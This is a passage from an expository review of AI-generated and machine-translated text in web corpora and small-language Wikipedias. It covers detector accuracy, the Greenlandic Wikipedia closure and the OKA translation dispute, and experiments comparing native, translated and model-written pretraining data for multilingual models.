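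The detectors also disagree about text with mixed authorship. When Visokay and colleagues tested essays and scientific texts that people had written with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. Either figure could be right, depending on what one wants to detect. He and Govindan chose not to count human text that a model had only polished, and their method misclassified at most 3 of 328 sites with such text. The Pew and Dolezal figures include AI-assisted pages. A writer in Nairobi who has a chatbot correct her grammar may still be publishing her own opinion, so a count of AI-assisted pages would overstate the loss of independent views. In Graphite's sample, though, Pangram marked only 1.9% of articles as AI-assisted, which suggests that models wrote most of the flagged articles almost entirely.

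False alarms can also follow a pattern. Binoculars tends to flag passages that language models have memorized, and it led He and Govindan's system to label a site hosting the Bible as AI-written. Much of the available text in the smallest languages is biblical, so developers who applied such a detector to them would need to check that it was not deleting human translations. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mixed English with another language, perhaps because of the sites' templates.

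Even the corrected estimates depend heavily on one detector. Visokay and colleagues used Binoculars as a second check on English pages, but their analysis suggests it did hardly better than chance on single pages. By He and Govindan's estimate, pairing their method with a commercial detector would find more of the newest AI text but cost over 300 times as much, a serious obstacle for anyone filtering billions of pages.

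### What filters let through

Filtering may also change the share of AI-written text. A study by He and Govindan gives a rough idea of what ordinary filters do, because it borrowed rules designed for cleaning training data. They started with 50 million pages from recent crawls and kept only English prose of at least 200 tokens, which left 32% of the pages. Applying the borrowed rules reduced this to 27%, and removing pages that mostly duplicated others on the same site reduced it to 21%.

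The study counted only sites that still had 15 pages after filtering, and AI-written text dominated a fifth of them in 2026. Filtering rules of this kind remove clutter, so chatbots' tidy paragraphs, which end in full stops, may pass easily. The study did not measure the AI share before filtering, so the rules may have raised or lowered it, but they clearly did not keep AI-written text out. Widely translated text may also pass easily, because Thompson and colleagues found that GPT-2 could predict it better than other text, and some developers use such predictability as a sign of quality.

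Removing duplicates can change a small language's text more than English text. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues looked for duplicates across all their crawls, while the previous HPLT release had looked only within each crawl or source. The number of languages that took at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia fell from more than 20 to seven. Many of the removed documents were copies of the same articles, so little unique text was lost. Oepen and colleagues also machine-translated very high-quality English documents to create new training text for under-represented languages.

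The South Slavic team had native speakers inspect the largest sites, which catches problems that general rules miss. A few people can do this because a small number of sites supply much of the text, but the method does not cover the thousands of small sites.

A developer could also reduce AI text by favoring sites that many others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the best-connected sites contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 27.5% on the least connected and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. But excluding the least connected sites would discard far more human writing than AI text, since nearly three quarters of their pages contained no AI text. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, along with many personal pages, and much of the human writing on them is by people who publish nowhere else.

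## Case reports from small-language Wikipedias

Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 340 languages. For many small languages, it is one of the few clean text collections that anyone can download, even though the Cherokee edition has only 1,113 articles and the Cree edition has 187.

Developers also use Wikipedia to decide what else goes into a corpus. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program widely used to sort Common Crawl by language was trained on Wikipedia articles, and that some quality filters favor web pages that resemble Wikipedia. If an edition is full of bad text, these programs may let through more pages with the same faults. A translation system trained on those pages may then produce worse translations, which people can post as new articles. The case reports document the bad text in Wikipedia editions much better than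 the later steps in this loop.

### Six million articles by one bot

About 20 million people speak Cebuano, most of them in the Philippines. Cebuano Wikipedia has over six million articles, and a single program called Lsjbot made almost all of them, according to a 2026 post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, by a developer of tools for small editions. Such bots insert names and figures from a database into fixed sentences. Tatariya and colleagues give an example of formulaic text from the Wikipedia in Pangasinan, another Philippine language, where the articles on three regions consist of the same three sentences with different figures for population, households and area.

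Tatariya and colleagues cleaned every Wikipedia edition except English the way developers normally clean web pages. They removed characters from scripts that the edition's language does not use, then exact copies of articles, then near-copies. This removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the text. The Cebuano edition lost 80% of its articles as near-copies. The edition in Yoruba, a widely spoken Nigerian language, lost almost 60% as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "Reference".

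The team then trained small models on 50 editions before and after cleaning, and tested how well they could sort texts by topic. Most scores barely changed, which suggests that the models had learned little from the removed articles. The Cebuano model improved by about 12 points out of 100. The model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, got worse by the same amount after cleaning removed more than half of its edition's 13,000 articles, so keeping repetitive text may be better when an edition is small enough.

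Repetition mostly distorts the number of articles. A developer who judged languages by this count would take Cebuano for one of the best-documented languages in the world. Ordinary deduplication corrects much of this, but it does not help when the articles are all different and written in incorrect language.

### The closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. The committee's decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (Meta-Wiki, 2025), describes most of the articles as short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate. These often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator,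 who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been finding and deleting this text.

The committee also stressed that only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in twenty years. People in Greenland seemed to view the project negatively. So the project never had a community of native writers for machine translation to drive out. The decision doesn't include a count of machine-translated articles.

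Eurac Research's *Greenland*, an essay by Mattia Zeba, summarizes reporting from 2025 on the same edition. Kenneth Wehr, who had tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who could not read it. Zeba warns of a "doom loop" in which AI systems learn from such pages and then translate even worse. This fear is reasonable for a language with little other text online, but Zeba cites no test showing that such pages made a system's Greenlandic worse. He also writes that Danish dominates Greenland's administration and upper secondary schools, which may help explain why so few people wrote articles in Greenlandic, although it is a living language with official backing.

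The committee sent the remaining articles to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers prepare new editions. The move doesn't remove them from any corpus that developers had already downloaded, but it makes a new start possible. Nawat, an indigenous language of El Salvador, got its own full edition in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator, according to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026). The project was dormant for many of those years until a group of volunteers revived it.

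### Mixed dialects and missing editors

Some errors are much harder to spot than nonsense. The Seediq, an indigenous people in the mountains of central Taiwan, have four dialect communities that share one language label. At a workshop with the community, described on Diff, the organizers asked xAI's chatbot Grok to consult Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese into Seediq. Community members found the result mostly understandable, with some odd grammar and wording. On closer reading, the group noticed that it mixed features of several dialects.

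The organizers could not tell whether the system had failed to distinguish the dialects or they should have named one in the request. A single paragraph from one model is little evidence of what models usually do. But only someone who knows the dialects could have caught the mistake, and if many people published such paragraphs, a later model might learn the mixture as ordinary Seediq. The source language here was Chinese, so content from languages other than English can also spread this way.

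The participants decided that Seediq Wikipedia would refuse AI-generated content for now, because it had too few people to check such content. Wikipedias in much larger languages have the same shortage. In May 2026, Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles, 84 editors active in the past month and three administrators, according to the developer's post on Diff. That is about 370 articles for each active editor, and Wikipedia usually counts people as active if they have made a single edit in 30 days. Kannada Wikipedia had five administrators and Hindi Wikipedia had about seven.

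Checking articles carefully is slow. In December 2025, eight volunteers held an online event where they improved 20 articles in Ga, a Ghanaian language, according to Diff's *Strengthening Indigenous Languages on Wikimedia Projects* (2026). They fixed inconsistent spelling, incomplete translations and formatting. At that rate, going through Gujarati Wikipedia once would take 1,540 such events.

English Wikipedia has enough editors to respond to AI-generated text. During 2025 and 2026 they introduced fast deletion for it, restricted articles written by language models and organized a cleanup project. An edition with 84 active editors could copy the rules but would struggle to enforce them.

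### Articles made with Wikimedia's translation tool

Wikimedia encourages translation through its Content Translation tool, which gives an editor a machine-translated draft of an article from another edition to correct and publish. According to Wikimedia Foundation research, the tool limits how much machine translation an article may contain, so some editors cannot publish and do not always understand why. Since 2023 the drafts can come from MinT, a service that runs open translation models on Wikimedia's servers. MinT covers more than 200 languages, over 70 of which had no machine translation before.

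The developer who warned about Gujarati also reports that the tool has worked well in India. The total number of articles made with it across the Indic-language editions grew from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years, and editors deleted them less often than articles written from scratch. Articles made with the tool are also deleted less often across Wikipedia as a whole, but there are many exceptions. The table below uses figures from *Deletion statistics comparison*, a Wikimedia page with analyses by Megan Neisler and Krishna Chaitanya Velaga. The figures exclude articles by bots.

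| Edition and period | Translated articles deleted | Other articles deleted |
|---|---|---|
| All editions, April–June 2024 | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| Uzbek, April–June 2024 | 2,036 of 15,340 (13%) | 861 of 31,189 (3%) |
| Yiddish, April–June 2024 | 32 of 41 (78%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Swahili, April–June 2024 | 6 of 21 (29%) | 47 of 2,591 (2%) |
| Assamese, July–September 2023 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 29 of 426 (7%) |
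| Inuktitut, January–March 2023 | 202 of 202 (100%) | 20 of 44 (45%) |

Some of these differences involve only a few dozen articles and may be due to one careless translator, but others lasted. According to a task page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the foundation tracks its work, Kurdish had been among the exceptions for four quarters in a row. In the last quarter of 2023, however, there were only four exceptions, and overall 2.9% of translated articles were deleted, compared with 13.2% of other articles.

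A low deletion rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Articles written from scratch include jokes, advertisements and pages about obscure people, which editors delete however well they are written. A translated article covers a subject that another edition has already accepted. Deletion also requires someone to notice a problem, so a bad translation can survive in an edition with three administrators because nobody has read it. By the same logic, the deletion of all 202 Inuktitut translations shows that someone was checking that edition. Greenlandic Wikipedia might have had a low deletion rate if its one expert had left earlier.

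### The dispute over paid translators

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people by the hour to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. In three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles. OKA's founder describes the project's record in a Diff post, and most of the figures come from OKA's own review, which Wikimedia's Swiss chapter supported.

The review, from late 2025, compared AI drafts of 119 articles in ten language pairs with the published versions. Translators had changed 27% of the text. About three quarters of their corrections fixed problems that the AI had introduced, and the rest fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. This figure does not show how often a reader would have been misled, because it is a share of the errors rather than of the sentences or articles. The founder concludes that people should always review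 such drafts before publishing them.

The review covered 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours per article if all of it went into the 119 articles. Few small editions have that much editor time. Roughly half of OKA's articles are in Spanish or Portuguese, which translation software handles far better than Greenlandic, so drafts in small languages would probably need more work.

Other Wikipedia editors found OKA articles with invented citations and broken formatting, and some that the translators had clearly not read. In what the founder calls the most serious case, a translator added material that was not in the original and cited an unrelated page. After a heated discussion, Wikipedia's editors imposed restrictions, known as the "four strikes" rule, on OKA translators who repeatedly publish problematic translations. The founder welcomes the rule, though he would have preferred more openness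 to experiments with AI. He says that editors flagged well under 1% of the articles, but that figure includes only the problems people noticed, and he has the most at stake in the project's reputation.

OKA has since told its translators to leave out any sentence they have not checked against its cited sources. It is also testing a second language model that compares each translation with the original.

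### How common these problems are

These cases don't show how often small editions go wrong. The Greenlandic edition became well known because it was so bad, and OKA because people quarreled about it. Small editions with good articles rarely make the news. Closures aren't a reliable measure either, because an edition can close for lack of editors without containing any machine-translated text, and a bad one can stay open. By 2023 Wikimedia had closed 13 editions, and about 320 were still open.

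The audit by Tatariya and colleagues covers nearly all editions and is more encouraging. When they sorted editions into four tiers by how much text the cleaning removed, the best tier included 113 editions in the languages with the fewest resources. They take this as a sign that dedicated volunteers look after those editions. But the cleaning looks for repetition and foreign scripts, so machine-translated nonsense would easily pass if the articles differed from one another and used the right alphabet.

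Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, checked the origins of 889 articles on general concepts such as democracy and DNA, and flagged those that editors had made with Content Translation or that bots had created or mostly edited. These made up 44 of 106 articles (41.5%) in Swahili, compared with 15% in Hindi, 13% in Vietnamese and at most 7% in most European editions. Chen recognized bots by their usernames and could not detect translations that people had pasted in by hand, so the true figures may be higher. However, editors are most likely to translate articles on general concepts, while a Swahili article about a Tanzanian town, for example, may have no English original.

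These figures show how people made the articles, not how good they are. To estimate how common bad articles are, fluent speakers would have to read random articles from a random set of small editions, much as Oepen and colleagues had speakers read documents from their web corpus.

### Correct language and borrowed content

The case reports tend not to separate the question of whether an article's language is correct from the question of whether it contains anything its source does not. A flawless Gujarati translation of the English article on weddings would add nothing about how Gujaratis marry, while a badly spelled article by someone describing the weddings in her own district would add a good deal, although a quality filter might remove it. The main problem with Greenlandic Wikipedia was incorrect language. OKA's articles may be in excellent Spanish, but their content still comes mostly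 from the original articles.

Measures that make translations more reliable can also make them less independent of the original. OKA's new instructions forbid translators to expand on the original or draw inferences from sources it does not list. This is a sensible response to invented citations, but it rules out most of what a translator might contribute from another culture. Translators can still correct mistakes in the original, and such corrections made up about a quarter of the changes in OKA's review.

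According to Diff's *Wikimania 2026* (2026), Kepa Sarasola, who has worked on Basque Wikipedia since 2011, values translation tools because editors can translate some parts of an article and write others from scratch. A Basque editor might translate an explanation of how cheese ferments and then write a new section on local cheeses. A count of articles made with the tool would not distinguish such an article from one translated in full.

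Chen's main experiment bears on the question of content. It compared the opening sections of articles on 150 concepts in 20 languages, using software that measures how far apart texts are in meaning. The software handles some pairs of languages better than others, so Chen also measured the distance between articles on neutral subjects, such as chemical elements, numbers and colors. The adjusted distance for a concept is

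distance between the two articles − average distance between neutral articles in the same two languages.

Even the neutral articles were an average distance of 0.215 apart, compared with 0.062 for professional translations of the same English sentences into all 20 languages, so most of these articles are probably not close translations of one another. Articles on religion differed the most and those on science the least with all three programs that Chen tried, but with two of the programs, religion was not significantly further apart than the neutral subjects. Among single concepts, "sacrifice" and "censorship" had some of the largest adjusted distances, while articles on democracy and evolution were unusually alike.

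A large distance can mean that two communities disagree, or only that one article starts with history and the other with a definition. Chen did not check the distances against human readers' judgments. The adjustment can also hide the effect of translation in a heavily translated edition. Swahili articles on religion had an adjusted distance of 0.036, close to the average of 0.034, even though two fifths of the Swahili articles came from the translation tool or bots. If editors translated the neutral articles too, both distances would shrink, and subtracting one from the other would cancel much of the effect.

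## Training experiments that compare native, translated and generated text

Idahl and colleagues tested how translated text affects a model by training otherwise identical models, some on native text and others on MultiSynt/MT, their collection of English web pages translated into 36 languages. The models trained on translations did better on standard tests but worse on Norwegian idioms and local knowledge.

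### The same English pages in 36 languages

The team started with a random sample of 155 million English web pages, or about 100 billion tokens, from the part of Nemotron-CC that quality classifiers had scored highest. Nemotron-CC is NVIDIA's cleaned version of Common Crawl. Small translation models, with 75 to 230 million parameters, translated the pages sentence by sentence into all 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. Two much larger models also translated the sample, Tower+ 9B into 16 of these languages and Tower+ 72B into 5.

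In some small European languages, the result is far larger than any open collection of native text. The table compares it with HPLT 3.0, the web corpus that Oepen and colleagues built.

| Language | MultiSynt/MT (billion tokens) | HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 178.4 | 1.0 | 182 |
| Irish | 167.0 | 1.1 | 153 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 124.8 | 1.6 | 79 |
| Icelandic | 152.1 | 6.1 | 25 |
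| Danish | 122.0 | 62.7 | 1.9 |
| German | 112.1 | 609.3 | 0.18 |
| Spanish | 104.3 | 659.0 | 0.16 |

All the figures in the second column come from the same English pages. The Maltese version has 71% more tokens than the Spanish one without containing 71% more information, probably because the tokenizer splits Maltese words into more pieces.

Idahl and colleagues trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings. Some learned from the translated text in MultiSynt/MT and others from the native text in HPLT 2.0, because the newer version of HPLT was not yet available. The researchers averaged scores on a broad set of tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Models trained on translations matched the native baseline's final score after about 28 billion tokens, or 72% fewer, and their own final score was about 15%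 higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 40 points to 46.

The quality of the translation made no visible difference to these scores. In Swedish, the only language in which the team tried all three translation systems, the models trained on each system's output did equally well throughout training. Yet when native speakers of seven other languages rated sample translations, all of them ranked Tower+ first, well ahead of the small programs. Either a model can learn just as much from worse translations or the tests don't detect the difference.

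### Tests that come from English

Many of the tests are translated from English, including an Icelandic one with a question about why Nevada gets so little rain. Translated American web pages used to train a model probably cover the subjects of such questions, perhaps in similar wording. Danish training pages may contain more about Danish elections, allotment gardens and children's television, but a translated American test has no questions about those. Idahl and colleagues conclude that such tests partly measure how well a model has learned an English-speaking frame of reference.

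To check this, they used a program to find the 20 training documents closest in meaning to each test question, searching the native and translated collections together. If both collections covered the subject equally well, about half of the 20 would be translations. Translations made up 82% for ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and 53% for HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description. The cause may be partly the subject matter rather than the English origin, since quality classifiers tend to favor educational pages and several of the tests resemble school exams.

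Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation. A search for overlapping runs of words flagged only about one in 4,400 of the English source documents. The team trained two small models on the English text, one with the flagged documents and one without, and found no consistent difference between them.

Most of the tests also only require the model to choose an answer, so they are a poor measure of how well it writes. The team therefore had models continue 100 sentence openings in each of five languages, and used another language model, DeepSeek V3.1, to pick the more fluent of two continuations. Translation quality did matter in this test, with models trained on Tower+ output beating those trained on the small programs' output. DeepSeek rated all of these models at least as fluent as models trained on native text.

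In blind comparisons, however, human readers more often preferred the models trained on native text in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish. Norwegian Bokmål was the only language in which they more often preferred the models trained on translations. There were 482 judgments, about half of them in Swedish and only 20 in Spanish, so the result for any one language could easily change. The comparisons still suggest that language models are unreliable for judging whether another model sounds native.

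### Norwegian idioms and quiz questions

Idahl and colleagues then compared four models that differed only in their Norwegian training text. Two learned from native web text (HPLT 2.0 and 3.0) and two from translations (by Tower+ 9B and by the small programs). The tests came from NorEval, a set of 24 Norwegian datasets created by people. One test was to complete Norwegian idioms, and another was to answer multiple-choice questions about Norway and the wider world from quizzes by NRK, the public broadcaster.

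Both models trained on native text led on both tests throughout training, in Bokmål and in Nynorsk, the two official written forms of Norwegian. Training on native text also gave better average results across all 33 versions of the NorEval tasks.

The result for idioms is easy to explain. Norwegians say that someone in a fortunate position is "midt i smørøyet", in the middle of the pool of melted butter on a bowl of porridge. An English page wouldn't contain this idiom, and a program translating "in a sweet spot" into Norwegian would be unlikely to produce it. For the quiz questions, the English pages probably contained too little about Norway.

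On two other tests in the set, both English tests of common sense and elementary science that people had adapted for Norway, the models trained on translations were ahead by the later stages of training. The same four models could therefore rank in opposite orders depending on the test. The adapted tests differed from the others in both origin and subject, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But a developer who had used only the adapted tests would have concluded that native Norwegian text was the worse choice.

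### How far these results reach

The team trained each model only once, at a single size, so chance may have affected the exact figures. The Norwegian result is somewhat more reliable, since models trained on either of two native corpora did better than models trained on either of two sets of translations.

A more serious problem is that the corpora differed in quality as well as in origin. The English pages came from the top of a strict ranking, while the native text had been filtered much more loosely. Idahl and colleagues accept that the whole gain on standard tests could come from better source pages. Researchers could separate the effects of translation and page quality in German, because HPLT 3.0 has 609 billion tokens of it. They could keep only the best sixth and still have enough native text to train a model on 100 billion tokens. The same filter would leave almost nothing in Maltese.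 For small languages, the realistic choice is often between good translated pages and a small amount of native text of mixed quality.

Differences in quality can't easily explain the Norwegian result, because they should have helped the models trained on translations. The "native" text came from the web and accidentally included some machine translation, so the experiment may understate the advantage of text that people wrote in Norwegian.

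None of the five languages in the main comparison is small. Maltese and Irish gain the most text from MultiSynt/MT, but nobody has shown that their models improve as much as Danish or Italian ones. Machine translation tends to be worse for small languages, but these languages also have less native text to train on, so translated text could help them either more or less than it helps larger languages.

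### Earlier and larger translation projects

Researchers were training models on translations before MultiSynt/MT. According to Idahl and colleagues, Urbizu and colleagues (2023) found that translated text could compete with native text on standard tests in Basque, as did Doshi and colleagues (2024) for Indian languages. Later studies of Arabic, Indonesian and Tamil found that models benefited from translations but had linguistic or cultural gaps on particular tasks. The Norwegian experiment fits this pattern.

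Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*. They took 100 billion tokens of English pages that a classifier had rated as educational and translated them into nine languages, again sentence by sentence with a fairly small program. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the resulting 1.7 trillion tokens, which include the English originals.

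TransWebLLM averaged 44.4% on tests in Swahili, against 40.2% for Google's Gemma, a model twice its size. In Welsh, it scored 38.7%, against 32.3% for Gemma and 37.1% for a larger British model built to support Welsh. In French, which has plenty of native text, Gemma scored higher, with 49.8% against 46.1%.

The other models differed from TransWebLLM in size, design and training data, and nobody trained a matching model on native text, so these comparisons don't show that translated Swahili is better than native Swahili. They most likely show that a lot of translated Swahili is much better than very little Swahili of any kind. Most of the tests were translated or adapted from English ones, so they had the same bias as the standard tests in the MultiSynt/MT experiment.

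By October 2026, translation projects covered languages with hardly any native text online. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), from NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat, describes 2.83 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, all translated from English. The collection includes 41 billion tokens in Santali and 50 billion in Manipuri. The Manipuri text came from only 6.6 billion English tokens, so token counts can exaggerate how much text there is.

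About two fifths of the documents the team aimed to sample were questions and answers that a language model had already generated from web pages, like the translated questions and answers in K2-Horizon. The translating model had instructions to preserve facts and references to people, places and organizations, so the translations keep the English source's content.

The team tested part of the collection in the 12 languages with the most text. Mixing it with native text improved knowledge and reasoning scores over a baseline of public corpora. Three of the four tests were translations from English, and the fourth, MILU, has questions about India. Every document carries a label that identifies its English source, so a developer could find all the translations of one page and count them as a single source.

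### Translating other languages into English

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built FineTranslations by using the language model Gemma 3 27B to translate web pages from FineWeb2 into English from more than 500 languages, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026). *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) reports that the English translations total over a trillion tokens.

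Translation could bring other perspectives into English training data. A Telugu writer's opinion about how adult children should treat their parents is still that writer's opinion after translation, and an English-only model would otherwise not be trained on it.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) gives some evidence that content survives translation. Kunz trained a separate small English model on FineTranslations text from each of 24 languages. The text translated from Telugu was unusually hard for most of the other models to predict, apparently because it was full of names. A sample of it contained about 45,700 names of people, compared with 24,700 in a similar sample of native English. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil, two neighboring languages, predicted it better, perhaps because the texts share names and cultural vocabulary.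 The names show that the translated pages were about different people, but they are weak evidence about whether opinions also survive translation.

Translation did hurt the style of the text, however. None of the 24 models predicted native English as well as a model trained on native English. When trained on a gigabyte of text, all 24 were also worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The models that predicted English best tended to be trained on translations from languages that Gemma translates well. So translations from small languages, which may offer the perspectives that are hardest to find elsewhere, are likely to be the worst.

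Some of what makes a text culturally specific is the hardest to translate. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) points out that idioms, proverbs and references to local customs depend on knowledge that the words don't state, and that standard measures of translation quality often miss errors in translating them. For example, a translation that turns a proverb into a platitude may still score well on these measures.

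Two other problems limit what FineTranslations can add. Many pages in small languages are already machine translations from English, and translating them back adds worse copies of text that an English corpus may already have. The amount of text also varies greatly between languages. By Kunz's count, FineWeb2 has 35 billion words of Czech but 128 million of Kinyarwanda and 72 million of Zulu. A developer who used the whole collection as it stands would get roughly 500 words from Czech for every one from Zulu.

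Kunz tested grammar and the ability to predict text. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model trained on FineTranslations gives a wider range of opinions than one trained on ordinary English pages.

### Corpora that models write

Translation starts from a complete document, but in a newer approach, language models write the whole corpus from a small set of human texts used as seeds. *It's All Training* (2026) describes one such corpus, SYNTH, which has nearly 80 billion tokens. Its seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most from a list of 50,000 "vital articles" that Wikipedia's editors consider the most important. The developers added articles on law, medicine and chemistry, and some pages from Wikibooks, mainly recipes.

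One model wrote questions about each passage, and another wrote answers with step-by-step reasoning. The developers varied the type, difficulty, style and language of the questions, and the kind of person supposedly asking, to keep the questions from sounding alike. The finished corpus is roughly a thousand times as long as the seed passages, which contain about 80 million tokens. The facts come mainly from the seeds, and most of the variety is in how the questions and answers present them.

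A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on ordinary multiple-choice tests than two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF documents. The other two needed separate post-training before they could answer such questions.

In another test, the developers asked a larger SYNTH model about 600 subjects from good Wikipedia articles outside the seed set. It declined to answer about 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the seed set. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% for seed subjects. A similar model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time on the outside subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. Declining to answer was better than answering wrongly, but expanding the seed text a thousandfold had not taught the SYNTH model much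 about subjects the seeds left out.

The choice of seeds therefore largely determines which cultures the model can learn about. The developers acknowledge that their seeds reflect what matters to English-speaking Wikipedia contributors, and that this also suits the standard tests. About a fifth of the text is in other languages, mostly European ones, but it comes from the same English-centered seeds. Even when the question is in French, the reasoning is in English. The developers name seeds from native-language sources as a next step, and the method seems to allow this.

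### The model that does the writing

The model that generates the text matters as well as the seeds. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) compared ten models as "teachers" that generate examples for post-training smaller models. They trained 240 smaller models on examples in Arabic, Czech, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish, then scored each teacher on the quality of its examples and the performance of the models that learned from them.

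Bigger teacher models were not reliably better. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, came first, while a Llama model with 70 billion came ninth. Scores tended to be higher in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. German, with about 6% of the crawl, had the highest scores, and Arabic, with 0.65%, had the lowest. The rank correlation was 0.89, but it seems to be based on six points, one for each language. None of the six is a small language, so the experiment is only weak evidence of what would happen in Yoruba or Santali.

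If the pattern holds, generated text will be worst in the languages where it is most needed. The starting material may also matter. For German, the best method on average was to have the teacher generate new questions and answers. For Arabic and Indonesian, having the teacher answer existing questions or translate English ones usually worked better, although results varied by teacher. Existing questions can come from real users and raise concerns that a model might not generate, but translated questions reflect the concerns of English speakers.

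### Indian languages and Indian sources

*BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate attempt to generate text with local content. The Indian company Krutrim produced about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, and used a classifier to find web documents about India so that the text would be rich in Indian cultural context. Even so, most of the corpus started from English documents.

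| Starting material | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English web documents | 382.9 | 70% |
| Web documents in Indian languages | 62.9 | 12% |
| AI-written English text, translated | 55.3 | 10% |
| Invented personas, some with a document | 37.2 | 7% |
| Mathematics and reasoning problems | 4.8 | 1% |
| Web searches on neglected Indian topics | 0.13 | 0.02% |

The first row isn't simply foreign material, since an English document can be about India and many Indians write in English. But the English sources averaged 150 words, and the texts a model generated from them averaged 414. The model had to supply much of the difference, either by spelling out what the source implied or by adding what it had learned in training.

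The method in the last row seems the most promising for cultural content, although its scale is tiny. Krutrim's team collected more than 10,000 topics from Wikipedia's categories on India, removed those that the corpus already covered, and searched the web for documents about the rest. This method looks for missing topics, whereas the others mostly produce more text about topics that the available documents and models already cover.

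The team compared BhashaKritika with web text by continuing the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each. Both versions scored 28% on MILU, the test of knowledge about India, where guessing would score about 25%. The version trained on BhashaKritika did slightly better on sentiment and cause-and-effect questions, but worse on recognizing paraphrases (74% against 78%) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The generated text was therefore a fair substitute for web text on most tests, but there was no sign that it taught the model more about India. A model this small may have been unable to show such a gain.

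Manoj and colleagues also measured stereotypes in the Hindi text. Their method trains a program to place words that appear in similar contexts close together, then checks whether one group's names lie nearer to favorable words than another's. An effect size above 1 usually means a strong stereotype. For stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims, the effect size was 1.43 in the source web documents and 1.14 in the textbook-style text that models generated from them. Caste stereotypes were strongest in the text from invented personas, at 1.09. Asking a model to imagine an Indian person may produce text whose Indian details are mostly clichés.

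This test came closer than any other in these projects to measuring moral outlook, but word associations are a crude substitute for it. The other tests measure knowledge, reasoning, grammar and idiom. A model could complete every Norwegian idiom correctly and still give a Norwegian employee American advice about when to contradict the boss. Researchers could test for that by asking the four Norwegian models questions on which surveys show that Norwegians and Americans disagree. Native text might matter more for such questions than it does for idioms, or it might hardly matter at all.

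### More text or more content

Whether synthetic text adds cultural content depends on what else is in the corpus. Pages translated from English add new content to a corpus that is otherwise all Danish. If the corpus already includes the English originals, the translations may help the model use in Danish what it learned in English, but they add no independent perspective. By the same reasoning, FineTranslations adds most to a corpus with little text in languages other than English.

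Generated text can add new content to a corpus when the model works from documents the corpus lacks, such as local newspapers or recorded interviews. Including the originals would usually be better, though. Generating text from them makes most sense when there are too few for a model to learn from directly, or when their owners allow summaries but not copies. Without new documents, the model can draw only on its own training, so generating more text mostly makes the corpus larger without adding new content.

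Idahl and colleagues recommend using translations alongside native text rather than instead of it. This is difficult for the smallest languages. If a developer combined all the Maltese text in MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 3.0, only about 0.5% of it would be native. Training on the native text four times would raise its share to about 2%, but Manoj and colleagues cite research suggesting that model performance starts to decline after about four passes over the same text. To raise the share much further, the developer would have to leave out most of the translations or find more Maltese written by people.

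## Whether today's models, and people who write with them, sound alike

The experiments with native and translated corpora mostly tested what models know and how well they write. Research on opinions usually uses finished models, so it cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of post-training.

### Giving models a values survey

Researchers usually compare a model's values with the World Values Survey, in which interviewers ask people in many countries the same questions about religion, family, work and politics. For example, people rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers put such questions to a model and check which country's answers its own most resemble. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that the answers of five models, prompted in English, were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European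 countries.

A model may express different values when people write to it in different languages. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese with three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. They asked each model to imagine surveying a few random people on a topic and to write down the answers. The prompts didn't name a country, since people rarely tell a chatbot their nationality. Another model labeled each imaginary answer as for or against. If seven out of ten were in favor, the tested model's score for that topic was 0.7. The team then correlated the scores across all topics with the shares of real people in favor.

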